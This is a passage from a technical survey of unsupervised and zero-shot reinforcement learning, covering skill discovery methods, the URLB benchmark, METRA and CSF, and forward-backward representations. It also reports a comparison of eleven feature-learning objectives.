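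Two small grid worlds illustrated why both parts might be needed. The agent had to fetch keys to open passages on the way to a target. With one key, VISR succeeded more often than APT, an earlier method by Liu and Abbeel that has the entropy bonus but no skill codes. With two keys, APT did much better than VISR.

The main test used Atari video games. Agents played for 250 million steps without rewards, then had 100,000 steps with rewards, or just under two hours of play. APS spent up to 40,000 of these steps trying random codes and fitting z to the rewards by linear regression, and the rest on fine-tuning. Scores are percentages, with random play at 0 and an expert human at 100:

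| Method, 26 games | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| VISR, as originally published | 64 | 12 |
| VISR with the same fine-tuning as APS | 69 | 32 |
| APT | 70 | 48 |
| APS without fine-tuning | 81 | 49 |
| APS | 99 | 59 |

A few games with very high scores raise the means, so the medians better describe a typical game. The best method without pre-training had a mean of 70 and a median of 42. APS also beat VISR when both had the same fine-tuning, which suggests that much of its advantage came from exploration. Later comparisons took both features and exploration data from APS.

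### The Unsupervised RL Benchmark

These methods had been tested in different environments, with different learning algorithms and amounts of data. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark to compare them under the same conditions. The benchmark has three simulated bodies with four tasks each. A two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run and flip, a four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run and jump, and a robot arm has to reach four different positions. An agent trains with a body for up to 2 million steps without a task reward, then gets 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on each task. A score of 100% means matching an agent that trained on the task's reward for 2 million steps.

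The benchmark's eight methods shared one learning algorithm and differed mainly in their intrinsic reward. The best reached 40–70%. Methods that learned skills, including DIAYN and APS, never had the best average on any task and did worse as a group than methods that rewarded surprise or novelty. When agents received joint positions and speeds instead of images, starting from random weights was competitive with most pre-training methods. In half of the 18 comparisons over time, longer pre-training did not help or made results worse.

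A year later, Laskin, Liu and colleagues, in *Contrastive Intrinsic Control for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, blamed the small size of the skill codes. APS could handle codes of at most 10 numbers, so many different behaviors had to share similar codes. Their method, CIC, uses codes of 64 numbers. It trains one network on transitions and another on codes, with a contrastive loss that makes each transition's output similar to that of its own code and dissimilar to those of other transitions. On the benchmark's tasks with joint data, CIC scored 79% higher than APS and 18% higher than ProtoRL, the next-best method overall. These figures come from ten runs per task, excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results.

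CIC did best when its reward contained only the entropy bonus. On the walker and four-legged tasks, this version averaged 0.80 of the expert score, compared with 0.62 when the reward also included the discriminator. The discriminator was therefore more useful for shaping the features than for rewarding the agent. CIC also lacks VISR's main convenience, because its codes aren't weights on features and the agent has to find a good one by trial. It uses a crude search that sets all 64 numbers in the code to the same value and tries several values between 0 and 1.

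### Did episode endings reveal the task?

CIC also questioned whether the skills learned by earlier methods were truly unsupervised. DIAYN's best-known results came from OpenAI Gym, where an episode ends as soon as a robot such as the one-legged hopper loses its balance. The environment's designers had therefore built in the judgment that falling is a failure. An agent that collects positive reward at every step will learn to stay upright in such an environment, whatever the reward is meant to encourage.

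The term −log p(z) in DIAYN's reward affects whether the agent tries to prolong an episode or end it. Without the term, the reward log q(z | s) is never positive, so the best strategy would be to end the episode as soon as possible. With the term, the reward is never negative as long as the discriminator does better than chance. Eysenbach and colleagues note in an appendix that this encourages the agent "to stay alive", and they suggest removing the term in environments where finishing quickly is the goal.

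To measure the effect, Laskin and colleagues trained three agents on two versions of the hopper. One used DIAYN, another used a curiosity method called ICM that rewards prediction errors, and the third got a reward of 1 at every step. In the Gym version, the constant reward produced the highest task score, and DIAYN scored above ICM. In the DeepMind Control version, every episode lasts 1,000 steps whether or not the robot falls. There, DIAYN and the constant reward scored almost zero. ICM did better, but the best score in that version was only about 3, compared with about 1,000 in Gym, so ICM hardly solved the task either.

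The experiment shows that DIAYN's good task scores on the hopper can come from the episode endings alone. The endings don't explain the variety of DIAYN's skills, since a constant reward gives an agent no reason to learn both running and backflips.

The evidence on APS is less direct. Its best results came from Atari, where staying alive longer often means scoring more. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2021), a separate Atari study, therefore included a baseline that received a constant reward, which favors survival. A novelty reward scored higher, so survival can't account for everything an unsupervised agent achieves on Atari. On the walker and four-legged robot tasks, where episodes have a fixed length, APS averaged 0.49 of the expert score even after fine-tuning. However, APS lost more than the survival signal in moving from Atari to simulated robots, and no experiment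 separates the possible causes of its weaker results.

### Keeping the behavior as well as the weights

Most of these methods reuse pre-training by copying the network weights and fine-tuning them. Campos and colleagues argue that this wastes part of what the agent learned, because fine-tuning soon overwrites the exploratory behavior. Even an agent with good features must find the reward before it can learn from it.

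Behavior Transfer keeps the pre-trained policy unchanged and trains a new policy beside it. At random moments the old policy takes control, usually for a few steps but occasionally for many. The new policy also has an extra action that lets the old one choose the next move. The agent learns from all of this experience, and can ignore the old policy once it has learned better behavior. In practice, its use of the extra action peaked early in training and then declined.

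For pre-training they used Never Give Up, a reward for reaching states that are new both within the current episode and over the agent's lifetime. Their agents trained on 16 billion game frames, compared with 1 billion for VISR and APT, and eventually outscored both without any task reward, although VISR and APT had used some. Because the amount of data differed as well as the objective, this comparison is weak evidence about which objective is better.

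On 12 games, Behavior Transfer reached a median of 368% of the human score with randomly initialized weights. The same learning algorithm reached 196% without the old policy, and removing either of the two ways of using that policy reduced the result to 224%. Copying weights sped up early learning, mainly in games with frequent rewards, but wasn't enough in the hardest exploration games. Copying weights and using the old policy worked well together.

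The pre-trained policies also helped on tasks where they performed badly. In a modified Ms. Pac-Man, agents earned points only for eating ghosts and lost 10 for each pellet they ate. The pre-trained policies often had very low or negative scores under such rewards, yet agents that explored with them learned better than agents that didn't. Each result averages only three runs. The agents also trained with rewards for up to 5 billion frames, which is far from zero-shot transfer.

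### Mutual information re-examined

In 2024 a method called METRA outperformed earlier skill-learning methods, and its creators attributed this to abandoning mutual information. METRA rewards each step by

(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

This reward has the same form as the eigenoption reward. Its undiscounted sum over an episode equals the distance the agent has moved through feature space in the direction z, so the sum doesn't stop growing once the skills are distinguishable. METRA constrains the distance between the features of consecutive states to prevent the features from growing without limit.

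Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, argue that mutual information still explains most of METRA's success. They start from a contrastive lower bound on the mutual information between transitions and codes. Writing x for φ(s′) − φ(s), and z′ for a randomly drawn code, the bound is

E[x·z] − E[ log E[exp(x·z′)] ]

When steps are small and codes are spread evenly over all directions, the inner logarithm is approximately ‖x‖²/2d. Maximizing the bound therefore aligns each step with its code and penalizes the average squared step length. METRA's training loss does nearly the same thing. METRA's stated constraint limits every step to a length of 1, but the algorithm only enforces this on average. After 20 million steps with the simulated ant, Zheng and colleagues measured an average squared length of 0.988, with some steps longer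 than 1 and others shorter.

METRA's reward for the policy is only x·z, which omits the second part of the bound. When Zheng and colleagues put that part back into the reward, the agent failed to discover skills. So mutual information is a good objective for learning the features but a bad one for the policy to maximize directly. This agrees with CIC's results, although CIC used a different reward.

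The simplified method, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains φ with the contrastive bound and learns the successor features of x, so that ψ·z gives the action value. Across six simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, CSF covered about as much ground as METRA on most tasks, more with a robot arm called Robobin and less with a four-legged robot. It reached goals more reliably than METRA with the ant but less reliably on three other tasks. Replacing the product x·z with other ways of comparing steps and codes ruined performance, so the linear form that lets a code act as a set of weights also matters for learning the skills. The experiments covered goals and trained higher-level controllers, but not arbitrary rewards converted directly into codes, and the paper leaves open whether the method scales to environments with many objects.

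People sometimes call such a set of skills a behavioral foundation model (Eysenbach, 2025, *RLDM 2025 Tutorial on Self-Supervised RL*). Other models of this kind learn their features with a separate objective, but they still need varied data.

### Exploring for a real robot

Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem with a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. They used the forward-backward method, which learns features and successor features together and is the subject of the next section. When the simulated robot explored with random task vectors, its data came mostly from a narrow range of slow movements, and it dragged its feet. Adding a second reward, for smooth motion, fixed the dragging but reduced exploration further, probably because the robot could earn that reward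 by standing still.

FB-MEBE estimates how densely the replay buffer covers different states and picks rarely visited ones as goals. The probability of picking a stored state is roughly proportional to 1/density², so a state in a region one-tenth as dense is up to 100 times as likely to be chosen. The features of the chosen state become the task vector, as in the ring example. The robot explores this way 80% of the time and uses random task vectors the other 20% of the time.

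Hu and colleagues tested the policies on 17 velocity-tracking tasks and a set of body-tilting tasks, with five training runs per method. FB-MEBE had the highest average on velocity tracking, and its advantage was largest at high speeds. On the tilting tasks, it matched the best alternative, which picked goals evenly from the buffer and learned faster. FB-MEBE did better at large angles and worse at small ones, which the robot often encounters without seeking them out.

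The policies then ran on the physical robot without further training. The robot followed joystick commands, including walking forward with its body pitched at 15° and turning with its body at a height of 0.32 meters. The paper describes the movements as stable and natural but gives no success rate for the hardware tests.

Human knowledge again guided the exploration, this time deliberately. For velocity tracking, the density estimate used only the robot's forward and sideways speed, and it ignored states in which the body tilted by more than 21.5°, since these were usually falls. For the tilting tasks, it used only the body's orientation. DIAYN offered a similar option in 2018. Eysenbach and colleagues improved the ant's navigation by showing the discriminator only the ant's center of mass. FB-MEBE could in principle explore the full state, but density estimates get worse as the number of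 dimensions grows.

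## Forward-backward representations

The methods so far choose features by one criterion, such as smoothness or how well they distinguish skills, and learn successor features by another. The forward-backward method (FB), which Touati and Ollivier introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), uses a single criterion for both. It trains two networks whose product predicts how often the agent will visit each state. As a result, one network learns to output the features and the other learns to output their long-run totals.

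### The successor measure

Dayan's successor representation needs a finite list of states. In a continuous space, the chance of landing on any exact state is usually zero, so the successor measure counts visits to regions instead. For a region X, it is

M^π(s, a, X) = Pr(s₁ in X) + γ Pr(s₂ in X) + γ² Pr(s₃ in X) + …

This is the expected discounted number of visits to X after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π.

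To get back to single states, FB compares these visits with the replay buffer. Let ρ be the distribution of states in the buffer. The density m^π(s, a, s̃) is the number of discounted visits near s̃ divided by the share of the buffer near s̃. If a region holds 1% of the buffer and the density there is 30, the agent will make 0.3 discounted visits to it. The value of a policy is then an average over the buffer:

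Q^π(s, a) = E[ m^π(s, a, s̃) r(s̃) ], with s̃ drawn from ρ

Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, showed how to learn this density from single transitions. Their method uses the fact that every transition reaches some state and so carries information about how to get there. The more obvious approach, treating every state as a goal and giving a reward of 1 for reaching it, fails in a continuous space because a random trajectory never hits a chosen goal exactly. They also split the density into two factors, though only for one fixed policy.

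### A forward map and a backward map

Touati and Ollivier extended the split to a whole family of policies, one for each task vector z:

m^{π_z}(s, a, s̃) = F(s, a, z)·B(s̃)

π_z(s) = the action a that maximizes F(s, a, z)·z

Both maps output d numbers. The forward map F describes where the agent is heading, given its state, its action and its task. The backward map B describes a state as a destination, and is the same for every policy and starting point. Substituting the product into the formula for Q gives

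Q(s, a) = E[ F(s, a, z)·B(s̃) r(s̃) ] = F(s, a, z)·E[ B(s̃) r(s̃) ]

The last average depends only on the reward, and it is the task vector: z = E[r(s)B(s)].

Suppose there are two rooms, left and right, and the agent can step into either one from anywhere. The discount is 0.5 and the buffer contains both rooms equally often. Let B(left) = (1, 0) and B(right) = (0, 1). If the agent always steps right, it makes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 discounted visits to the right room. Dividing by the room's share of the buffer gives a density of 4, so F = (0, 4). If it steps left once and then always steps right, it makes one discounted visit to each room, so F = (2, 2).

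Suppose the left room gives a reward of 1 and the right room gives 3. The task vector is ½·1·(1, 0) + ½·3·(0, 1) = (0.5, 1.5). Stepping right scores (0, 4)·(0.5, 1.5) = 6, and stepping left scores (2, 2)·(0.5, 1.5) = 4. Both values are correct, and the higher one is for stepping right, which is what this policy does.

Touati and Ollivier proved that if both equations hold exactly for every z, then π_z with z = E[r(s)B(s)] is optimal for any bounded reward r. The proof is the same as for universal successor features, with F in place of ψ.

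They also showed that if F·B misses the true density by at most ε on average over the buffer, for every starting state and action, the policy's value falls short of the optimum by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and rewards of at most 1, the shortfall is at most 3, when the best possible value is 100. But the density averages 100 in this case, so the networks would have to be accurate to about one part in ten thousand.

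### The training loss

The loss comes from a Bellman equation for visits. The visits to s̃ are the chance of arriving there in the next step, plus γ times the visits from the next state onward:

M^π(s, a, s̃) = P(s̃ | s, a) + γ E[ M^π(s′, π(s′), s̃) ]

Dividing by ρ(s̃) and inserting the product F·B gives the error for one pair of states:

F(s, a, z)·B(s̃) − P(s̃ | s, a)/ρ(s̃) − γ F̄(s′, π_z(s′), z)·B̄(s̃)

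The agent knows neither P nor ρ. It doesn't need them, as the derivation by Touati and colleagues shows. They square the error and average it over states s̃ drawn from the buffer. The probability of drawing s̃ is ρ(s̃), which cancels the denominator in the cross term, and an average over P is just an average over the next states that the agent recorded. Up to a constant, the result is

E[ (F(s, a, z)·B(s̃) − γ F̄(s′, π_z(s′), z)·B̄(s̃))² ] − 2 E[ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ]

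Here s, a and s′ form a stored transition, s̃ is an unrelated state from the buffer, and z is a random task vector.

The second term lowers the loss when the product is large for s′, the state that came next. The first term uses unrelated pairs of states and trains the prediction for s̃ from the current state s to equal γ times the prediction from the next state s′. So if the agent has learned that s′ leads to s̃, it learns that s leads there too, and knowledge of how to reach s̃ spreads backward one step at a time.

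The bars mark target networks, which are slowly updated copies of F and B that the loss treats as fixed. Without them, each update would also shift the value the networks are trained to match. When actions are continuous, another network learns to output the action that maximizes F·z. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) still builds on this loss.

The loss depends only on the product of F and B, so it stays the same if F is multiplied by ten and B is divided by ten, or if any invertible linear transformation of B is cancelled by a matching change to F. FB therefore adds the orthonormality penalty from Wu and colleagues' Laplacian loss, which brings the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ close to the identity matrix. The penalty still allows rotations of the features, but they are as harmless here as for weighted sums of Laplacian features.

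### Does the training converge?

F depends on the policies because it counts their visits, and the policies depend on F. The usual proof that repeated Bellman updates converge requires each update to shrink the distance between any two estimates. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) showed that FB's update lacks this property. Repeated updates may still converge, but nobody has proved that they do.

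They also trained FB in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answer. After 100,000 updates, the error in the density had leveled off at about 0.04. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns F and B only for the policy that gathered the data, then picks actions that maximize F·z. This removes the circularity, and its errors fell below one millionth within 40,000 updates. The two errors aren't directly comparable, though, because one-step FB estimates the visits of a single known policy, which is much easier. It also improves on the data-gathering policy only once, and some tasks need several rounds. One-step FB still did better on average in the benchmarks of Zheng and colleagues.

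### From rewards and goals to task vectors

If the reward is a known function, the agent computes z by averaging r(s)B(s) over its buffer. If it only has samples of the reward, it averages over those, provided they come from the same distribution of states as the training data. If the agent is rewarded only at a single goal g, the average has one term, so z = B(g) up to a positive factor, which does not affect the policy.

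Task vectors for different places can be added or subtracted to specify new tasks. Touati and Ollivier used z = B(g) − λB(h) to reach g while avoiding h, where λ sets the penalty for visiting h, and z = B(g₁) + B(g₂) to go to the nearer of two goals. The best action values for reaching either goal are not the sum of the values for each, but adding the vectors still works because F can depend nonlinearly on the combined z it takes as input.

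The experiments covered a four-room grid, a continuous maze, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pac-Man. For single goals, success increased with d, and the best FB agents matched agents trained specifically to reach goals. In Ms. Pac-Man, the goal-trained agent learned nothing until its past experience was relabeled with goals it had reached by accident. The results average three runs. For tasks with forbidden areas or pairs of goals, the only evidence is example trajectories, without success rates.

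### What "all rewards" means with finitely many features

The theorem assumes an exact factorization. In a finite environment, one exists if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. Zheng and colleagues proved that no smaller d is enough when visits include the starting state and action. The two-room example needs only two features for its four pairs because it counts visits starting from the next state and its B ignores actions. In a continuous space, d would have to be infinite, and larger networks don't help because the limit comes from d, the length of the list they output.

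With a realistic d, FB has the same limitation as successor features. Any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with every feature in B adds nothing to E[r(s)B(s)], so the agent behaves as if that part were zero. Touati and Ollivier proved that when F is the best fit for a given B, the policy π_z is optimal for the projection of r onto the span of B. Its loss on r itself is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest gap between r and that projection. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists later alternatives that don't assume linear rewards, such as proto successor measures, but they require a discrete codebook of policies.

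FB's advantage is that its loss selects the span of the features, and a designer can enlarge that span by raising the number of features, d, without inventing another criterion. For a single policy, the best B captures the directions in which the successor measure is largest. If the dynamics are reversible, these are again the smooth Laplacian eigenvectors. In the full method, many policies share one B, and Touati and Ollivier expect the same preference for long-range patterns but cannot prove it. Their results on a four-room grid are consistent with this. With 25 features, the estimated values around a goal were blurred and the agent often stopped right next to it, while using 75 features greatly reduced the blur.

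An agent may need fewer features if it only has to choose good actions, not predict their values. In the two rooms, suppose the single feature is B(left) = 1 and B(right) = −1. Then z is half the difference between the two rewards, and the agent can use its sign to choose a room. The average reward is lost, but it doesn't affect the choice. Touati and Ollivier's theorem also covers this case, because it still holds if the density equals F·B plus any term that is the same for every action.

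### Why F contains successor features

Write C for the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ over the buffer. Add up the features B(s̃) over all future visits, using the factorization for the number of visits:

discounted sum of future B = E[ B(s̃) B(s̃)ᵀ ] F(s, a, z) = C F(s, a, z)

Dividing by C shows that F holds the successor features of φ(s) = C⁻¹B(s). In the two rooms, C is half the identity matrix, so φ is (2, 0) for the left room and (0, 2) for the right. Two discounted visits to the right room give (0, 4), as before. The least-squares weights for this φ simplify to E[r(s)B(s)], which is FB's formula for z. If the normalization is perfect, C is the identity and φ equals B.

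An exact FB solution always provides successor features, but a pair of features and successor features need not factorize the successor measure. In the most damaging case, φ and ψ are zero everywhere, which satisfies ψ = φ + γψ exactly even though the agent has learned nothing. Blier and colleagues point out that an earlier deep-learning method had to reconstruct its input from the features to avoid this collapse.

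Zero is not a solution for FB because it would mean the agent never visits any state. If the product F·B is a small positive number p for every pair and the targets are still zero, the first term of the loss is p² and the second is −2p, so moving away from zero lowers the loss. Repeating the update drives a constant product toward 1/(1 − γ), the total number of discounted visits. The loss therefore needs no separate mechanism to prevent total collapse, although it can't supply information about states missing from the buffer.

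### Single steps and long-run visits

Setting γ = 0 and removing z from the loss gives a method that factorizes single-step transitions instead of long-run visits. Much theoretical work assumes that single-step transitions have such a compact description, but Touati and colleagues argue that this is a poor assumption for physical systems. A robot's joints barely move in one time step, so any smooth function of the state has almost the same value afterward. The transition matrix P is then close to the identity matrix, which preserves every pattern equally, so no small set of patterns dominates.

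The ring from the section on Laplacian features shows the difference. Suppose it has 100 states and the agent steps left or right at random. The wave that completes k cycles around the ring is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue μ = cos(2πk/100). Its eigenvalue in the successor measure is μ/(1 − γμ), which approaches μ/(1 − μ) as γ approaches 1:

| Cycles around the ring | Strength in one step | Strength in long-run visits |
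|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 506 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 126 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.809 | 4.2 |

In a single step, the tenth wave is still four-fifths as strong as the first, so a model that drops it makes a large error. In long-run visits, it is less than 1% as strong. Over time, the random walk's position comes to depend only on roughly where it started. A short list of features can describe most of that dependence, which helps explain why FB can work with 50 or 100 of them.

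### Choosing what B can describe

Covering every possible reward in a large environment would take a very large d, and people rarely care about most of those rewards. Touati and Ollivier therefore allow B to take only part of the state as input, while F still takes all of it. In Ms. Pac-Man, F received four recent screen images and B received only the character's position on the screen.

The theorem then covers every reward that depends on position, whether or not the dependence is linear. Using the coordinates (x, y) directly as features for successor features would allow only rewards of the form ax + by, which can't single out a goal in the middle of a map.

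Restricting B's input also rules out some tasks. The Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to avoid monsters because being caught ended the episode before it reached its goal, and F could predict this from the images it received. But no task vector could have specified staying close to a monster, because B's input did not include the monsters' positions. The designers must judge which rewards will matter before training, and changing the restriction later means training again.

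### Soft forward-backward representations

An ordinary reward adds up over visits, so visiting a state twice as often earns twice as much. Some objectives don't have this form, such as covering all states evenly or matching the behavior of a demonstrator who acts partly at random. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) extends FB to any objective that is a differentiable function of the distribution of visits.

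Ordinary FB can fail on these objectives because its policies may all be deterministic. For example, the objective might be to use two actions equally in a single state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action, so the entropy of its choices is 0, while the best policy picks each action with probability 1/2 and has entropy log 2, or about 0.69.

Soft FB keeps the factorization but trains the policies with a bonus for randomness. The probability of an action is proportional to

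exp( F(s, a, z)·z + H(s, a, z) )

where H is the discounted future entropy of the policy's own choices, which a separate network learns. Scaling z now matters, since a longer z gives the task more weight relative to the bonus. In the practical version, z always has a length below 1. A length of 0 makes the agent act uniformly at random, and a length near 1 makes it almost deterministic.

Bagatella and colleagues proved that, with exact training, for any such objective some z gives a policy as close as desired to the best one. Their proof uses the fact that any policy π that gives every action a positive probability is optimal for the reward log π(a | s) plus the entropy bonus. If the best policy excludes some actions, mixing in a little uniform randomness gives them positive probability and lowers the objective only slightly. The proof uses rewards that depend on the action, but the B they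 trained takes only states as input, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply to their experiments.

The theorem also gives no formula for z, so for a new objective the agent draws 1,024 task vectors, estimates the visits each would produce, and keeps the best. It can estimate visits by reweighting buffer states with F·B, but these weights are often inaccurate. Bagatella and colleagues therefore also trained a generative model that produces samples of future states.

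They first tested the method in a simple plane where the agent's first action determines its position for good. These are some of the scores, averaged over three runs:

| Objective | FB | Soft FB | FB with generative model | Soft FB with generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Imitating a random demonstrator | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Even coverage | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
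| Reward with a constraint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Average of all seven objectives | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

Better estimates of visits improved ordinary FB more than random policies did, and the large gains came from using both together. The constraint result is very uncertain (±0.52).

The second test used the simulated walker, cheetah, four-legged robot and maze from the DeepMind Control benchmark, with five runs each. On ordinary rewards, soft FB matched FB when z was long, and beat it on the four-legged robot. On coverage and imitation, its largest gains were in measures that include the agent's actions. When a walker imitated a noisy expert, soft FB learned to act as randomly as the expert, which cut the mismatch in states and actions together from 9.4 to 1.5, but it barely reduced the mismatch in states alone, from 5.35 to 5.25. With the cheetah and the four-legged robot,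 it also matched the expert's states somewhat better.

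## Which feature-learning objectives work: an eleven-method comparison and later tests

Each objective described so far comes with an argument for why its features should be useful, but ranking the objectives requires a common test. In a 2022 study, revised in 2023, Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward (FB) representations, Laplacian features and APS with eight other ways of learning φ, using the same data and nearly the same procedure for training policies. Two of the three researchers had invented FB, so later results from other teams are an important check.

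### Eight more objectives

The simplest option is not to learn φ at all. Random features are the outputs of a network h whose weights w₀ keep their random starting values:

φ(s) = h(s; w₀)

Four objectives train φ together with a helper network, f or g, which the agent discards afterward. An autoencoder squeezes the state into d numbers and tries to reconstruct the state from them:

E‖f(φ(s)) − s‖²

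An inverse dynamics model guesses which action led from one state to the next, so its features only need to describe things the agent can influence:

E‖g(φ(s), φ(s′)) − a‖²

Next-state prediction uses the current features and the action to predict the raw next state:

E‖f(φ(s), a) − s′‖²

Latent next-state prediction aims for the next state's features instead, so the network doesn't have to reproduce every joint angle or pixel:

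E‖f(φ(s), a) − φ̄(s′)‖²

The bar again marks a slowly updated copy. This loss can reach zero if all states get the same features, and the slow copy makes that outcome less likely.

The other three objectives concern which states follow which. Contrastive learning pulls together the features of states that lie close on the same recorded trajectory, and pushes apart those of unrelated states. If s_k is the state k steps after s, and s̃ is a random state from the buffer, the loss is

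−E log( exp(cos(χ(s), φ(s_k))) / E exp(cos(χ(s), φ(s̃))) )

Here χ is a second network, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. Touati and colleagues drew k at random, with an average of 2.5 steps (1.25 in the maze), so this objective mostly covered the near future.

A low-rank transition model is the single-step version of FB from the previous section. It factorizes the probability of the next state, relative to how common that state is in the buffer:

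P(s′ | s, a)/ρ(s′) ≈ χ(s, a)·φ(s′)

Touati and colleagues proved that if the factorization is exact, successor features built on φ give optimal policies for every reward. In that case, two rewards with the same average E[φ(s)r(s)] have the same expected value after every action, so the same policy is optimal for both.

The last objective factorizes long-run visits, but only for the policy π that gathered the data:

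m^π(s, s̃) ≈ χ(s)·φ(s̃)

It uses the FB loss without task vectors, which makes it the closest relative of FB among the ten alternatives.

### Data and design

The data came from ExORL, a collection of exploration records for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from stored transitions. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) introduced the collection. The researchers let agents explore without a task, then computed a task's reward for each stored transition and trained a policy on the result. Offline agents tend to overrate actions that are missing from their data, and special algorithms had been designed to counter this. With exploratory data, ordinary algorithms matched or beat the special ones. A single dataset also served several tasks. In the walker environment, exploratory data gave 106% better multi-task performance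 than data collected for a particular reward.

Fixed data also makes features easier to compare, because a better score can't come from better exploration if every method learns from the same transitions.

Touati and colleagues used four environments. In a four-room maze, a point has to reach 20 different goals, which together count as one task. The two-legged walker, the cheetah and the four-legged robot ("quadruped") have four tasks each, making 13 in total. Every method except APS trained on each of three replay buffers, collected by APS, ProtoRL and RND, which rewards an agent for reaching states where one network fails to predict the output of another, random network. APS could only use its own buffer, because it learns its features while exploring. This gave 403 combinations of method, task and buffer, each repeated with ten random seeds.

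All methods learned 50 features, or 100 in the maze. The researchers specified each task by giving the agent 10,000 states labeled with rewards or, in the maze, the goal. Scores are relative to TD3, a standard algorithm, trained offline on the same buffer with the reward for that one task. A score of 100% means that the agent matched TD3 without any task-specific training.

The researchers tuned one set of training settings by hand on the walker with the RND buffer, then used it for every method. This avoided tuning each method to each task, but it may have hurt the performance of methods that needed other settings. For the ten alternatives to FB, they trained only the product ψ·z instead of every entry of ψ, because the policy needs only that product, and this improved performance.

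### Results

FB reached 81% of the specialist's performance on average, and 85% with the RND buffer. Laplacian features came second with 74%, and did best on the ProtoRL buffer, with 78%. No other objective worked reliably across environments and buffers. Average returns on the RND buffer, out of a maximum of 1,000, show how uneven the others were:

| Features | Maze | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
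|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9 | 258 | 230 | 685 |
| Autoencoder | 4 | 422 | 277 | 536 |
| Inverse dynamics | 4 | 511 | 350 | 198 |
| Next state | 8 | 527 | 267 | 702 |
| Latent next state | 8 | 76 | 289 | 610 |
| Contrastive | 736 | 117 | 357 | 332 |
| Low-rank transitions | 759 | 640 | 13 | 403 |
| Low-rank long-run visits | 532 | 621 | 255 | 663 |
| Laplacian | 707 | 613 | 242 | 505 |
| FB | 710 | 654 | 513 | 606 |

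The methods ranked so differently across environments that a test in only one could have made almost any of them look best. Low-rank transitions did best in the maze but failed completely on the cheetah. Inverse dynamics did best on the cheetah with the other two buffers, averaging 688 and 653 against 583 and 504 for FB, but it did badly on the quadruped.

The buffer mattered too. Contrastive features scored 736 in the maze with RND data but only 12 and 19 with the other two buffers. Touati and colleagues suspect the contrastive loss is noisy because it depends on randomly sampled pairs from recorded trajectories. Factorizing the long-run visits by temporal-difference learning avoids that sampling and worked much better on the walker and the quadruped.

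APS explored well, but its features were poor. On the data it collected, APS averaged 71 on the walker, while FB averaged 600 with the same transitions.

Touati and colleagues also tried a method that trained only on reaching single goals and then combined goal descriptions to form other tasks. With RND data, it scored 84% in the maze and 62% on the quadruped, but only 17% on the walker and 2% on the cheetah. The low walker and cheetah scores suggest that learning to reach each state separately doesn't teach an agent to run.

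The percentages make next-state prediction look much better than it was on the quadruped with ProtoRL data, because they divide by the score of the TD3 specialist, which was very low there. All the environments were deterministic, so the ranking might differ in environments with random events.

### Why good descriptions failed in the maze

The maze's state consists of a position (x, y) and a velocity. An autoencoder and the two prediction methods can all reconstruct it from very few numbers, yet all three scored close to zero. Their features described the state well enough but failed because rewards have to be linear in them.

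A weighted sum of x and y can't peak at a goal in the middle of a map, so the agent heads for a wall or a corner instead. Laplacian and FB features are curved functions of position, so a weighted sum of them can peak there.

Touati and colleagues confirmed that the failing methods had too few independent features. They measured the share of independent directions in the 100-number feature vectors that varied by more than a tiny threshold. This share was between 15% and 38% for random features, the autoencoder, inverse dynamics and the two prediction methods, and 100% for all the methods that worked. Plots of the autoencoder's features looked like a map of the maze, although that method failed, while plots of the Laplacian features were unreadable.

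But this count doesn't predict success elsewhere. On the quadruped, next-state prediction also kept only 15% of its directions but got the highest average in the table. Random features kept all of their directions on the walker but did badly.

### Why random features did well on the quadruped

Touati and colleagues called the success of random features on the quadruped surprising and did not explain it. The agent may have learned little more than how to stand, which would hardly test its features. In the DeepMind Control code, a quadruped that stands upright without moving earns half the running reward, and the running scores with random features were almost exactly half the standing scores (487 and 966 with the APS buffer, 465 and 919 with RND data). FB got similar running scores, but it must have moved to earn 712 for walking with APS data.

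The result also depends on how the agent learns its successor features. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, tested 512 random features on the quadruped with RND data and a different loss for ψ, and got an average of only 171. In another experiment, they kept the learned features the same and changed only the loss for ψ, and the quadruped's average fell from 613 to 270. Quadruped scores alone are therefore weak evidence about φ.

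### HILP: features that measure travel time

HILP, which Park, Kreiman and Levine introduced in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* (2024), makes the distance between two states' features match the time it takes to travel between them. For a state s and a goal g, the network estimates this time as

d(s, g) = ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖

For each stored transition from s to s′, training moves the estimated travel time d(s, g) toward 1 + γd(s′, g), or toward zero if s is already the goal. HILP uses an expectile loss, which penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, so the estimate approaches the shortest travel time found in the data. An ordinary squared error would average over good and bad routes, because some transitions lead away from the goal.

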